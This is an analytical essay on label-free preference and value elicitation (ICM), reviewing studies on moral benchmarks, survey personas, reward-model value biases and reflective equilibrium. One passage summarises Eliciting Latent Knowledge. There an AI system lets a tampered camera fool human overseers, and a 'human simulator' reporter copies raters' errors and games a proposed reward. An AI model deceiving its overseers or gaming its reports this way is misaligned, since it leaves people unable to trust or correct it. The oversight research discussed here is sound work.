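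If a method did label B as better because it was longer, this would be hard to detect, because the labels would be coherent and a check for contradictions wouldn't reveal it. Mahbub and colleagues asked models about pairs of mutually exclusive survey answers and counted how often the models accepted exactly one. Models did this more often with ICM's labels as examples than with gold labels. Someone who chose between the two sets of labels by consistency would therefore have picked ICM's, whether or not those labels were more accurate.

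Testing a method on the usual benchmarks first may not reveal these failures. Canavan and colleagues point out that those benchmarks lack these difficulties, so a method can do well on them and still fail on the data people need it for. By assumption, nobody has the correct labels for that data, so the failure may stay hidden until it causes serious harm.

This problem is harder to detect in preference judgments because people disagree about them so much. Suppose a method always labels the longer response as better, and the longer response is more useful in 85% of pairs. A person who checks 20 random pairs will find about three labels that look wrong. Human raters often disagree more than that, so three disagreements in 20 would seem like an excellent result.

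The same person could expose the problem by checking 20 pairs in which the shorter response is clearly more useful, since every label would be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues similarly recommend inserting a distracting feature on purpose to see whether the method follows it. Another check needs no labels. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on one dataset and discovered that their top direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", for instance, "I confronted him" was at one end and "I smiled at him" was at the other.

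Checks like these depend on a person recognising the rival feature. Canavan and colleagues warn that real datasets may contain salient features people can't detect.

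## Whose values appear when the questions are moral or political?

When a prompt names a group, ICM's labels mostly follow the model's estimate of that group's majority view. Without a named group, the labels on everyday moral questions usually agree with the consensus of English-speaking annotators, many of them in the United States. There is much less evidence about whose values the labels reflect when the prompt uses an unqualified word such as "better" on contested questions, but the choice of base model probably matters.

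### Moral judgments without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used ICM to label moral judgments. They tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. Each prompt contains a claim, for example that it is polite to quit a job without notice, and the model labels it True or False.

That claim comes from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Alizadeh and colleagues sampled 2,024 of its yes-or-no statements. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models. They were more accurate than labels from the chat versions of the same models, even when the chat versions had many labelled examples in the prompt. Without ICM, the small Llama base model was barely better than chance and the large one was about 75% accurate.

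Giving every statement the same label can't explain these scores. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an early account of the project behind the Norm Bank, describes how its researchers made the statements by pairing rules of thumb with negated copies. For example, they paired the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others with the statement that it is rude to do so. Half the statements are therefore false, and answering "True" every time would score about 50%.

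Such pairs would suit a consistency rule, but Alizadeh and colleagues don't say which rules they used. A simple random sample of 2,024 from the roughly 478,000 statements would contain only about four complete pairs. If they sampled this way, nearly all of ICM's accuracy came from mutual predictability, which would be somewhat surprising because Wen and colleagues found that ICM usually collapsed on Alpaca without a consistency rule.

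Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the labels because, according to the paper, the models fine-tuned on human labels started as chat models, while those fine-tuned on ICM's labels started as base models.

The training sets were also small. Researchers built the Norm Bank for Delphi, a model that was trained on nearly 400,000 of the yes-or-no statements and classified new ones with 98.0% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting traces of the negation process. Still, the human labels probably contain a lot of information about this standard that ICM doesn't recover.

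### Results by type of moral question

Alizadeh and colleagues also used ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They took 1,024 questions from each of four of its five categories, leaving out virtue ethics:

- Commonsense morality asks whether a narrator did something clearly wrong, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat.
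- Deontology asks whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable. One excuse for not preparing for a meeting is not being in the mood.
- Justice asks whether a claim about fair treatment is reasonable, for example that someone deserves a new car from their boss for cleaning her house every day.
- Utilitarianism asks which of two experiences is more pleasant.

The table shows the accuracies that the paper states for particular models.

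| Category | Model | Base model, zero-shot | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

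Fine-tuning on human labels did better than the raw ICM labels here, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks. Some of the highest scores may be inflated, because ETHICS has been public since 2020 and the models may have seen its labels in pretraining. Alizadeh and colleagues don't report checking for this.

They attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for several people. That explanation doesn't fit the task very well, because Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to rank two scenarios by how pleasant each would be for the one person in it. For instance, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry pod.

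The wording of the prompt may be a better explanation. In the published example, the question is which statement is more *useful*, but the claim to be labelled is that statement A is more *pleasant* than statement B. Both statements describe an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In one he giggles and smiles, and in the other the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. The first is more pleasant, but someone looking after him might well find the second more useful. If the full dataset used the same template, some of the errors could come from a model judging which statement is more useful rather than which is more pleasant.

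These are also the only items in the study that ask for a comparison, so they are the closest to a preference judgment. Two of the models reached 60%, below the 68% that ICM achieved for general helpfulness on Alpaca.

### The people behind the answer key

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a critique of Delphi, argues that people need to know which moral views a "moral machine" expresses and whose they are. For these two benchmarks, we can answer both questions fairly specifically.

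*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Norm Bank's judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Many of the situations they judged came from two Reddit forums and an advice column. The team released the judgments as a record of what these people thought, without endorsing them as correct.

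The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When comparing pleasantness, they had to take the perspective of a typical person from the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately excluded hard cases. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, had several workers relabel each example, and threw out examples with low agreement. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason. This is sensible for a test of whether a model knows basic moral norms, but a score of 96% then shows agreement with a consensus on questions selected because people agreed about them.

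Success on questions that most people agree on may not carry over to disputed ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models matched people's judgments when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models tended towards the majority opinion and missed the range of views.

Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), five assistant models matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 80–89% of cases. The researchers also had the models and the annotators select the moral principles behind their verdicts. For questions about duties, the overlap between the two sets of principles was only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1. True-or-False labels don't record these principles, so a reward model trained on such labels could agree with people on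 familiar cases but disagree with them on new ones.

### The human-rights test

Alizadeh and colleagues took their test of social bias from the Delphi project. The test combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups, which makes 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". A second version describes an ideal world and replaces "have" with "should have". A model fails whenever it doesn't affirm a group's right.

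On average, the base models failed in 11.97% of cases and the chat models in 9.85%, while ICM's labels failed in 4.1%. ICM helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

A search that collapsed into answering "True" to every statement would also do well on a test like this. Its error rate would be 0% on the ideal-world version, where every statement should be affirmed, including the claims that people should *not* be held in slavery or tortured. No two statements contradict each other, so a consistency rule would not prevent this collapse.

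Answering "True" to every statement works less well on the present-tense version. An appendix to the paper marks seven of that version's 38 statements as reversed, for example that people "are held in slavery". If a model should reject those seven, answering "True" throughout would give an error rate of 7/38, or 18%. The 4.1% error rate appears to be for this version. Even if it is an average over both versions, answering "True" throughout would give about 9%. So if the team scored the reversed statements as the appendix suggests, the model can't have reached 4.1% by answering "True" to everything.

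A partial shift towards "True" could have, though. Suppose a model affirmed all 31 rights for every group, and also affirmed 22% of the statements about abuses. Its overall error rate would be

(7/38) × 22% ≈ 4.1%

Alizadeh and colleagues don't report how the errors divide between rights and abuses, or how a rule of always answering "True" would score. A general lean towards "True" could therefore have caused much of the improvement. Adding false ideal-world statements, such as that women should be held in slavery, would show whether it did.

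Mutual predictability also gives ICM an advantage on this test. The same right appears with 213 different groups, so if most of those claims are labelled True, True is the easiest label to predict for the next one. Treating all groups alike is correct here, so the lower error rate does reflect correct behaviour. It may not carry over to a task where the groups appear in varied situations, such as job applications.

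Some of the "failures" may not be biases. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* points out that present-tense wording can lead a model to describe the world as it is. Someone who denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be reporting the law there, not approving of it. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% with the present-tense wording and 0.2% with the ideal-world wording. Both are below ICM's 4.1%, but Delphi had learned from many human judgments, including some about offensive remarks.

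### A reward model for moral judgments

To test ICM in assistant training, Alizadeh and colleagues used about 199,000 examples from the Norm Bank. ICM labelled 4,000 of them, and a first reward model based on Mistral labelled the rest, as in Wen and colleagues' June 2025 experiment. The final reward model was 71.3–75.4% accurate on held-out examples, which Alizadeh's team describes as close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels.

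This is lower than the 81% or more that ICM's own labels achieved on the Norm Bank, so accuracy seems to have dropped between the labels and the final model. The human-labelled baseline also looks weak. If it was only slightly better than 75%, it was far below the 86.9% that Jiang and colleagues report for Delphi on the Norm Bank after it was trained on only 0.1% of the examples. The tasks may differ, since the reward model chose the more morally reasonable of two responses. But matching a weak baseline is little evidence that ICM can replace good human labels.

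The team then trained one assistant against each reward model for 10,000 episodes. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of direct comparisons between the two, but the team doesn't say who or what judged them. If one of the two reward models did, the result would mostly show which assistant had learned to score well on that model.

### Inferring the views of a named group

Mahbub and colleagues put the choice of group, which they call a persona, into the prompt. Their procedure has four steps:

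1. Turn survey questions into claims about the group, such as that most people from Brazil would say women should have equal rights with men.
2. Have ICM label the claims True or False with a base model, separately for each group, and keep the highest-scoring result from several random starts.
3. Put the labelled claims into a prompt for the instruction-trained version of the same model, followed by a new question about the same group.
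4. Compare the answer with what the group said.

The claims are factual ones about what a majority would say, so a poll can check them. The study therefore tests the second of the four possible targets, the majority view of a named group. The model can judge these claims correctly even if it would answer the underlying moral or political question differently.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and four datasets. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions from many countries, and the team kept 180 that had answers from all 13 countries they studied. OpinionQA has questions from the Pew Research Center, with answers from Democrats, Republicans and independents. In Persona-Tailoring, the model picks the response that a certain type of user would prefer. In OvertonBench, the model writes an answer to a political question on a group's behalf, and another language model scores how well the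 answer represents the group.

| Dataset | No examples | ICM's labels as examples | Gold labels as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 66–85%, depending on the persona | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench (score out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

ICM's labels worked about as well as gold labels on the first three datasets, and slightly less well on OvertonBench. ICM's small leads on the two surveys are weak evidence that its labels are better than gold labels. On GlobalOpinionQA, for example, its score ranged from 65.8% to 79.1% across the four parts of the data.

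ICM's performance is impressive given that its labels were imperfect. For the 13 countries, between 72% and 89% of its labels were correct, while gold labels are correct by definition.

### The accuracy-matched control

To find out why imperfect labels worked so well, Mahbub and colleagues built a control by randomly changing ICM's labels until they were much less coherent, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. They kept the questions in the prompt the same, repeated this five times and averaged the results.

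ICM's labels beat the control on all four datasets. When the team repeated the experiment with six models, ICM's labels beat the control in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. In the exception, every method was near chance.

The size of the effect is less clear, because the main text and an appendix disagree. According to the main text, the control scored about eight points below ICM on both surveys and fell back to the zero-shot level on GlobalOpinionQA. The detailed results in the appendix put the control at 67.0% on GlobalOpinionQA, three points above zero-shot and less than five points below ICM. By those figures, the incoherent labels still provided about 40% of ICM's gain over zero-shot. Entirely random labels scored 61.4%, worse than no examples.

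The control shows that a model learns more from coherent examples than from equally accurate but incoherent ones. Because the team held accuracy fixed, the control can't show whether coherent labels are more likely to be correct.

Labels based on a stereotype could pass this test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group gives the conservative answer to eight of ten questions and the liberal answer to the other two. Labelling all ten answers conservative is 80% accurate and very coherent. Flipping two randomly chosen conservative answers in the correct labels also gives 80% accuracy, but it leaves six conservative answers and four liberal ones, with no clear pattern. A model that sees the first set will probably answer "conservative" to every new question and be right about 80% of the time, but it would be wrong on exactly the questions where the group differs from its reputation. A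 model that sees the second set may be less accurate overall, even though that set includes both of the group's liberal views.

Nobody seems to have checked how many of ICM's errors are of this kind. One could compare ICM's accuracy on questions where a group's majority disagrees with its usual side to its accuracy on the other questions.

### Groups and models for which it fails

On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM's labels improved accuracy a lot for Turkey and Jordan, brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and reduced accuracy for Brazil. On OpinionQA, they brought significant gains for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents.

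Independents have no shared outlook, since they include people who lean left, people who lean right and people who avoid politics. ICM searches for labels that predict one another, so it should be less accurate when a group's majority answers follow no strong pattern. About 76% of its labels for independents were correct, compared with 89% for Democrats and 90% for Republicans.

Mahbub and colleagues attribute low accuracy for some countries to pretraining data that contains little about a population or misrepresents it. They warn that this is likely in regions where fewer people are online. A model may then rely on what outsiders write about the country, which could still be coherent. However, Britain was among the three countries with the lowest accuracy despite the plentiful supply of British text, so something else must sometimes cause the problem.

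The smallest OLMo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM's labels than with no examples on three of the four datasets. The team concludes that a model needs to know enough about a group's values before ICM can elicit them. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did as well with ICM's labels as with gold labels, while most of the others recovered half to two-thirds of the gain from gold labels.

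Even an accurate label for a group is a poor guide to its members. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), researchers had models simulate 1,991 individual adults who had each made 20 decisions. Across 27 combinations of model and settings, the simulations matched the real person's decision only 51–57% of the time. The study didn't use ICM, but its result is a reason not to assume that a particular Republican thinks what most Republicans think.

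### Four targeted labels

Mahbub and colleagues tested their way of adding human labels on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. They added four human labels per country, one for the question with the least certain label in each of the four parts of the data. The table compares the final accuracy with that of two other ways to choose the questions. One of these, active learning, picks the questions on which the model is least confident when it answers from examples.

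| Country | Least certain under ICM | Active learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |

So few labels could plausibly help because, if a model can represent two coherent outlooks for Nigeria, one correct answer to a question where they differ may be enough to rule one out. The questions with the least certain labels are a good place to find such differences.

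But the experiment covers only three countries, one round of questions and a single random seed, and the ten other countries showed no significant change. The team picked the countries with the lowest scores, and those scores would tend to rise on a second run by luck alone. Luck is a less likely explanation for Nigeria's improvement, because the other ways of choosing questions did much worse there.

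Nigeria's reported gain is also confusing. A jump of more than thirty points from roughly 50% doesn't fit a final score of 70%. Either the starting score was below 40%, or the gain was a relative increase of about 33% from roughly 53%.

No Nigerians took part. The "human" labels were answers from the survey data, so each one was the majority view of a sample. A single person would be a less reliable source, and four people might disagree about what Nigerians think.

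### One outlook among several

In both surveys, the labels changed with the group in the prompt, even though the questions, base model and search stayed the same, and the labels for most groups were fairly accurate. The simplest explanation is that the model can represent many coherent outlooks and the persona in the prompt selects one. Coherence then helps determine the individual answers, but it can't determine which group to ask about.

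Some of the accuracy may have little to do with the persona, because different groups often give the same answer. For example, majorities in many countries would agree that women should have equal rights. Scoring the labels for one group against the answers of another would show how much naming the group adds to accuracy.

If this explanation is right, a prompt that only asks which response is "better" still selects an outlook, even though nobody chose it. Scores on ETHICS and the Norm Bank suggest that this outlook is close to a broad consensus on everyday morality. On disputed questions, the best evidence comes from reward models.

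### What "greatest" means to two families of models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, some based on Llama and others on Google's Gemma models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work had found that one Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

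The new study used 54 such questions, along with lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the *worst* thing.

The pretrained models showed the same difference before any assistant training. To compare the chat versions of the two families directly, the team calculated a score for each word:

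score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that the Gemma model answers with the word, and q is the probability that the Llama model does. A word with probabilities of 10% and 40% scores 0.35 with natural logarithms. The first part of the formula keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to give as an answer. For one pair of models, "Freedom" had the highest score out of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

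These differences are moderate. On average, communion words took five of the top ten places for the Gemma-based reward models and between three and four for the Llama-based ones, so both families rate love and friendship highly. Rating single-word answers is also a very different task from comparing two pages of business advice.

Still, the experiment comes close to testing what an unqualified value word selects, and the answer depends partly on the base model. When Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical human-labeled data, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many.

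ICM provides no such correction, because its labels come from the base model. If a Llama model leans towards independence and a Gemma model towards warmth, each may produce coherent labels that reflect its own lean, and a reward model trained on those labels would probably learn that lean. For the meal-delivery plan, this could decide a close choice between a blunt response and a kind one. Nobody appears to have tested this with ICM, but a researcher could easily do so by labelling the same comparisons with base models from several families and reading the pairs on which they disagree.

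The Llama chat model also seems to have a default viewpoint in politics, where Canavan and colleagues found label-free methods to be overconfident. On OvertonBench, without examples, it scored 4.75 out of 5 when it answered for Democrats and 2.80 when it answered for Republicans. ICM's examples raised the Republican score to 3.88 and barely changed the Democratic one. Assistant training and the language model that did the scoring may each explain part of that gap. But the gap suggests that the model's usual way of writing about politics is closer to the Democrats', and that naming Republicans in the prompt only partly makes up for this.

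## Could consistency single out what people would want on reflection?

Consistency alone probably can't single out what people would want on reflection. People who reflect remove contradictions from their judgments, but they also learn facts, weigh arguments and decide which of two conflicting judgments to give up. A search for consistent labels does none of these other things, so it will match the result of reflection only if the model already tends toward that result.

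The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. Reflection removes inconsistencies from a person's judgments.
2. A language model has learned from many human judgments, including many that people later revised.
3. The labelling that is most coherent according to the model therefore approximates what people would conclude on reflection.

Qiu and colleagues come close to making this argument when they call coherence optimisation a principled model of reflection in both humans and AIs. They suggest that a large reasoning model could think at length about everything in its training data and find the beliefs that explain the world most coherently. One of their historical examples is slavery, which they say people recognised as immoral because it was inconsistent with innate human rights.

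But one can remove that inconsistency either by rejecting slavery or by denying that enslaved people have those rights, as many defenders of slavery did. Both positions are consistent, so something other than consistency has to favour rejecting slavery. Qiu and colleagues add that people usually discover an ideology is mistaken when it clashes with something new, such as the idea of universal rights. An ICM search, though, introduces nothing new, because the model and the list of comparisons stay the same throughout.

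### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called "reflective equilibrium". A person using this method adjusts their principles and judgments to each other, in light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

The method starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly. The founder of the meal-delivery business would fail most of these conditions on first reading the two responses, because they don't yet know the delivery costs, have money at stake and strongly hope to hear something nice. An initial preference for the flattering response B therefore wouldn't count as a considered judgment.

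Suppose the founder then works out the costs but still likes B for its kindness. The founder also resents a friend who once praised a doomed café, and concludes that good feedback warns people about fatal flaws. This principle conflicts with the preference for B. The founder could become consistent again either by switching to the blunt response A or by deciding that the principle applies only when somebody asks for a warning.

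Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish doing this.

In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Norman Daniels compares narrow reflective equilibrium to working out the grammar a speaker uses, without asking whether they *should* use it. ICM is closer to the narrow kind, since it looks for a pattern that accounts for a set of labels and doesn't test that pattern against objections.

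### Does reflection only remove inconsistencies?

Daniels gives an example in which reflection does more than remove inconsistency. Many people initially think that rationing medical treatment by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. They may then notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so treating people differently at different ages, over a whole lifetime, need not create inequality between them. Some will then accept age rationing in certain conditions. Their original view was already consistent, and they changed it because they noticed a relevant difference between age and race.

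Similarly, the founder may have consistently preferred encouraging feedback for years, and may change their mind only after learning the drawbacks of each way of delivering it. Some philosophers also allow for moral conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche, say, and ends up with beliefs that break with their old ones.

Even when reflection aims at coherence, the kind of coherence matters. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence in a way that closely resembles mutual predictability. As Erik Olsson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis considered a set of claims coherent if each one becomes more probable given all the others. One example is the set of claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum the next day.

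ICM's score measures how probable each label is given the others, but not how much the others *raised* its probability. The difference can be measured in bits:

support = log₂ [P(label given the others) / P(label alone)]

A label whose probability rises from 50% to 90% gets 0.85 bits of support. One that stays at 95% gets none but adds slightly more to ICM's score. If a base model already strongly favours the longer response in every pair, the resulting labels can score well even though they hardly support one another.

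### Has the model learned from revised judgments?

A language model's training text probably includes judgments that people revised on reflection, but first reactions are likely to outnumber them. Predicting text well does not generally require giving the revised judgments more weight.

A researcher could ask for revised judgments in the prompt, with a claim such as "After learning what each delivery costs, the founder would prefer response A." This might work well, but the researcher would already have to know that delivery costs matter. The answer would also be a prediction about a typical founder, much like the persona labels that ICM produces for countries and parties.

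People can also reach different conclusions on reflection. Daniels explains that Rawls at first seemed to think everyone might converge on one wide equilibrium that included his theory of justice. Rawls later gave up this idea because complexity, uncertainty and differences in experience lead people who reason freely to different moral and philosophical views. For a model trained on all of these views, the most coherent labelling might match one of them or none.

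### Whose judgments does the search start from?

Reflective equilibrium starts from judgments that somebody holds. The original ICM search starts from eight random labels, and the version for larger datasets starts from the model's own predictions.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight initial judgments should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Catherine Elgin's view that they deserve a presumption in their favour, because a system can be coherent merely by ignoring whatever counts against it. Others give them no priority over later judgments. Both sides mostly agree that a person may revise their initial judgments.

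Wen and colleagues saw ICM recover from wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA. This ability is useful for questions of fact, where everyone should reach the same answer, but less desirable when the starting labels are a person's considered judgments, because two people with different aims may have good reason to reach different conclusions. For example, a founder who wants a profit and one who wants to run the business as a gift to an isolated town shouldn't get the same labels just because their plans look alike.

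One remedy is to keep the person's answers fixed during the search, as Mahbub and colleagues do with their few human labels. This goes further than Rawls, who treated even firm convictions as only provisionally fixed. A compromise is to use the penalised score in Qiu and colleagues' main theorem, with a person's considered judgments in place of the known correct labels. Suppose the person has made 100 such judgments and the theorem's chance of failure is set at 5%. A 10-bit labelling that matches 92 of the judgments would score 0.56, and a 30-bit labelling that matches all 100 would score 0.43. The search would therefore choose the simpler labelling and overrule eight of the person's judgments.

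This is a reasonable formal analogue of reflective equilibrium, but the person might not agree to give up those eight judgments. In Rawls's method, a principle has no effect until the person accepts it, whereas here the decision depends on which labelling is easier for the model to describe.

### Coherent systems that conflict or rest on bad foundations

Olsson describes two standard objections to treating coherence as a source of justification. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent set of beliefs could have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it gives no reason to think that they match anything outside the system. Both apply to preference labels. Labels that always favor the more useful response can be as coherent as labels that always favor the more flattering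 one, and both can be coherent without any connection to the founder's life.

Most coherence theorists reply by giving a special role to some beliefs, such as those close to experience. According to weak foundationalism, coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have a little justification, but it can't create justification from nothing. Lewis compared this to witnesses in court, whose agreement can lead to a verdict even when no single testimony would be enough.

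To see why the starting credibility matters, suppose five witnesses independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

| Chance that each witness is right | Chance that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 12% |

Agreement among witnesses makes their answer more likely to be right if each tends to be right, and more likely to be wrong if each tends to be wrong. It is also much weaker evidence if the witnesses copied one another, which is a concern for ICM because all its labels come from one model.

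Qiu and colleagues similarly reply that the search starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from its data. This is convincing for arithmetic and for what raters usually choose, where base models do better than chance. Whether it holds for reflective preferences is an open question. If a model tends to favour flattery in exactly the cases where people would later regret it, more coherence will make its labels worse, as with the witnesses in the bottom row.

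Moral philosophers have had much the same argument. Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs coherent can't justify them if they had no credibility to begin with, since fictions can be coherent too. He proposed relying instead on desires that survive criticism by facts and logic. Daniels replies that a person's desires come from the same society that may have biased their moral judgments. He thinks wide reflective equilibrium at least exposes the sources of bias to criticism. This reply gives little support to ICM because it depends on the wide version of the method, in which people test their judgments against outside arguments.

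Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium. This needn't be a problem for preferences, since two founders can reasonably want different feedback. But a developer who trains a single reward model has to choose one set of labels. It would help to run the search from many random starts and read the pairs on which high-scoring sets of labels disagree, instead of keeping only the top-scoring set.

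### Reporting what the model knows or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on AI oversight, describes the problem another way. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera goes on showing it. To predict that video correctly, the system would need information about the tampering, but a person watching would see nothing wrong.

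Developers could add a reporter, a component that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases that people fully understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would give identical answers in all of those cases:

- A direct translator converts the system's information into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond.
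- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

They differ only when people can't tell what happened. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, the simulator will fit the training data better because it copies their mistakes.

General constraints on the answers may not exclude the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the system's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that a person would find compatible with the video.

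For the business plan, a direct report would use whatever the model represents about the delivery costs and the founder's aims, whereas a simulation would give the verdict of somebody who had just read the two responses. Label-free methods have the advantage of not training on raters' mistakes, but the base model has already had plenty of practice at simulating people during pretraining.

Preferences also differ from the diamond. Whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone would say about it, but a reflective preference is what a person *would* say in better conditions. A good answer about preferences therefore also requires a kind of simulation, and its quality depends on which person the model simulates and what that person knows.

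| Simulated person | Does each delivery lose money? | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who hasn't checked the costs | No | B |
| Founder who knows the costs and wants a profit | Yes | A |
| Founder who knows the costs and wants to serve an isolated town | Yes | B |

All three people's preferences can satisfy asymmetry and transitivity, and each person could judge a hundred similar plans predictably. Consistency alone can't distinguish the three, a problem Farquhar and colleagues also raise about simulated beliefs.

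Checking the arithmetic would show that each delivery loses money, which would exclude the rater. To choose between the two founders, the researcher needs to know what the actual founder wants. The researcher could add a rule that missing a fatal flaw always makes a response worse. That rule would select A, but it is a value judgment and would be wrong for the founder who wants to serve the town.

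### A written constitution and human checks

When ICM labels responses by a constitution, Wen and colleagues propose that people write the constitution and check how the model interprets it, so values wouldn't be left entirely to the search.

Judging responses against a written constitution settles who sets the standard and lets others read and criticise it. If the constitution requires the assistant to warn users about problems that would defeat their aims, it favours response A much more clearly than a request for the "better" response does.

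The model still has to work out what the user's aims are, and whether a page of praise that misses the flaw breaks the rule or is merely unhelpful. It may also have to weigh one principle against another. If the constitution also tells the assistant to encourage people who have put effort into a project, that is a reason to prefer B. When ICM labels pairs by the whole constitution, the model weighs the principles internally. If ICM labelled the pairs separately for each principle, developers could see where the principles conflict, but they would have to decide how to combine the labels.

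Human checks could turn this into something like reflective equilibrium. When a checker disagrees with a label, the model may have misread the constitution, the constitution may need rewriting, or the checker may change their mind after hearing the reasons for the label. Working through many such cases, people would adjust their principles and judgments to fit each other. The model would supply the cases and a first verdict on each.

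This works only if the checkers are well informed. A checker who never works out the delivery costs might approve a label that favours B. Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight, a family of techniques that help people evaluate difficult work, for example by showing them criticisms written by a model. Their judgments would then depend partly on the quality of those criticisms.

Someone also has to adjust the judgments and principles to fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to bring the public into reflective equilibrium through surveys and interviews. In one study of social disadvantage, researchers revised their theory in response to what interviewees said. But if the public supplies the judgments and a philosopher supplies the principles, no single person adjusts both. The same could happen if contractors only mark labels right or wrong and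 developers only edit the constitution.

### A before-and-after test

A direct test would use cases in which people change their minds. The main evaluations of ICM, by Wen and colleagues and by Mahbub and colleagues, didn't measure what people thought after deliberating.

The test could work like this:

1. Collect pairs of responses in which one has a flaw that readers often miss, along with pairs that involve a conflict of values.
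2. Ask people which response is better, varying the order.
3. Give them the relevant facts and the best arguments for each response, and let them discuss the pair.
4. Ask them again, once straight away and once a few weeks later.
5. Label the same pairs with ICM, without giving the model the extra facts, the arguments or anyone's answers.
6. Compare the labels with both sets of verdicts on the pairs where the majority changed.

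Overall accuracy would hide the result. Suppose the majority changes its verdict on 80 of 1,000 pairs, and two methods are each 75% accurate on the other 920.

| | Matches first verdicts, all pairs | Matches later verdicts, all pairs | Matches later verdicts, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method that mostly follows first reactions | 74.6% | 71.4% | 30% |
| Method that mostly follows reflection | 71.4% | 74.6% | 70% |

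A method that ignored both sets of verdicts would score about 50% on the changed pairs. With 80 pairs, a score above roughly 61% would be hard to explain by chance.

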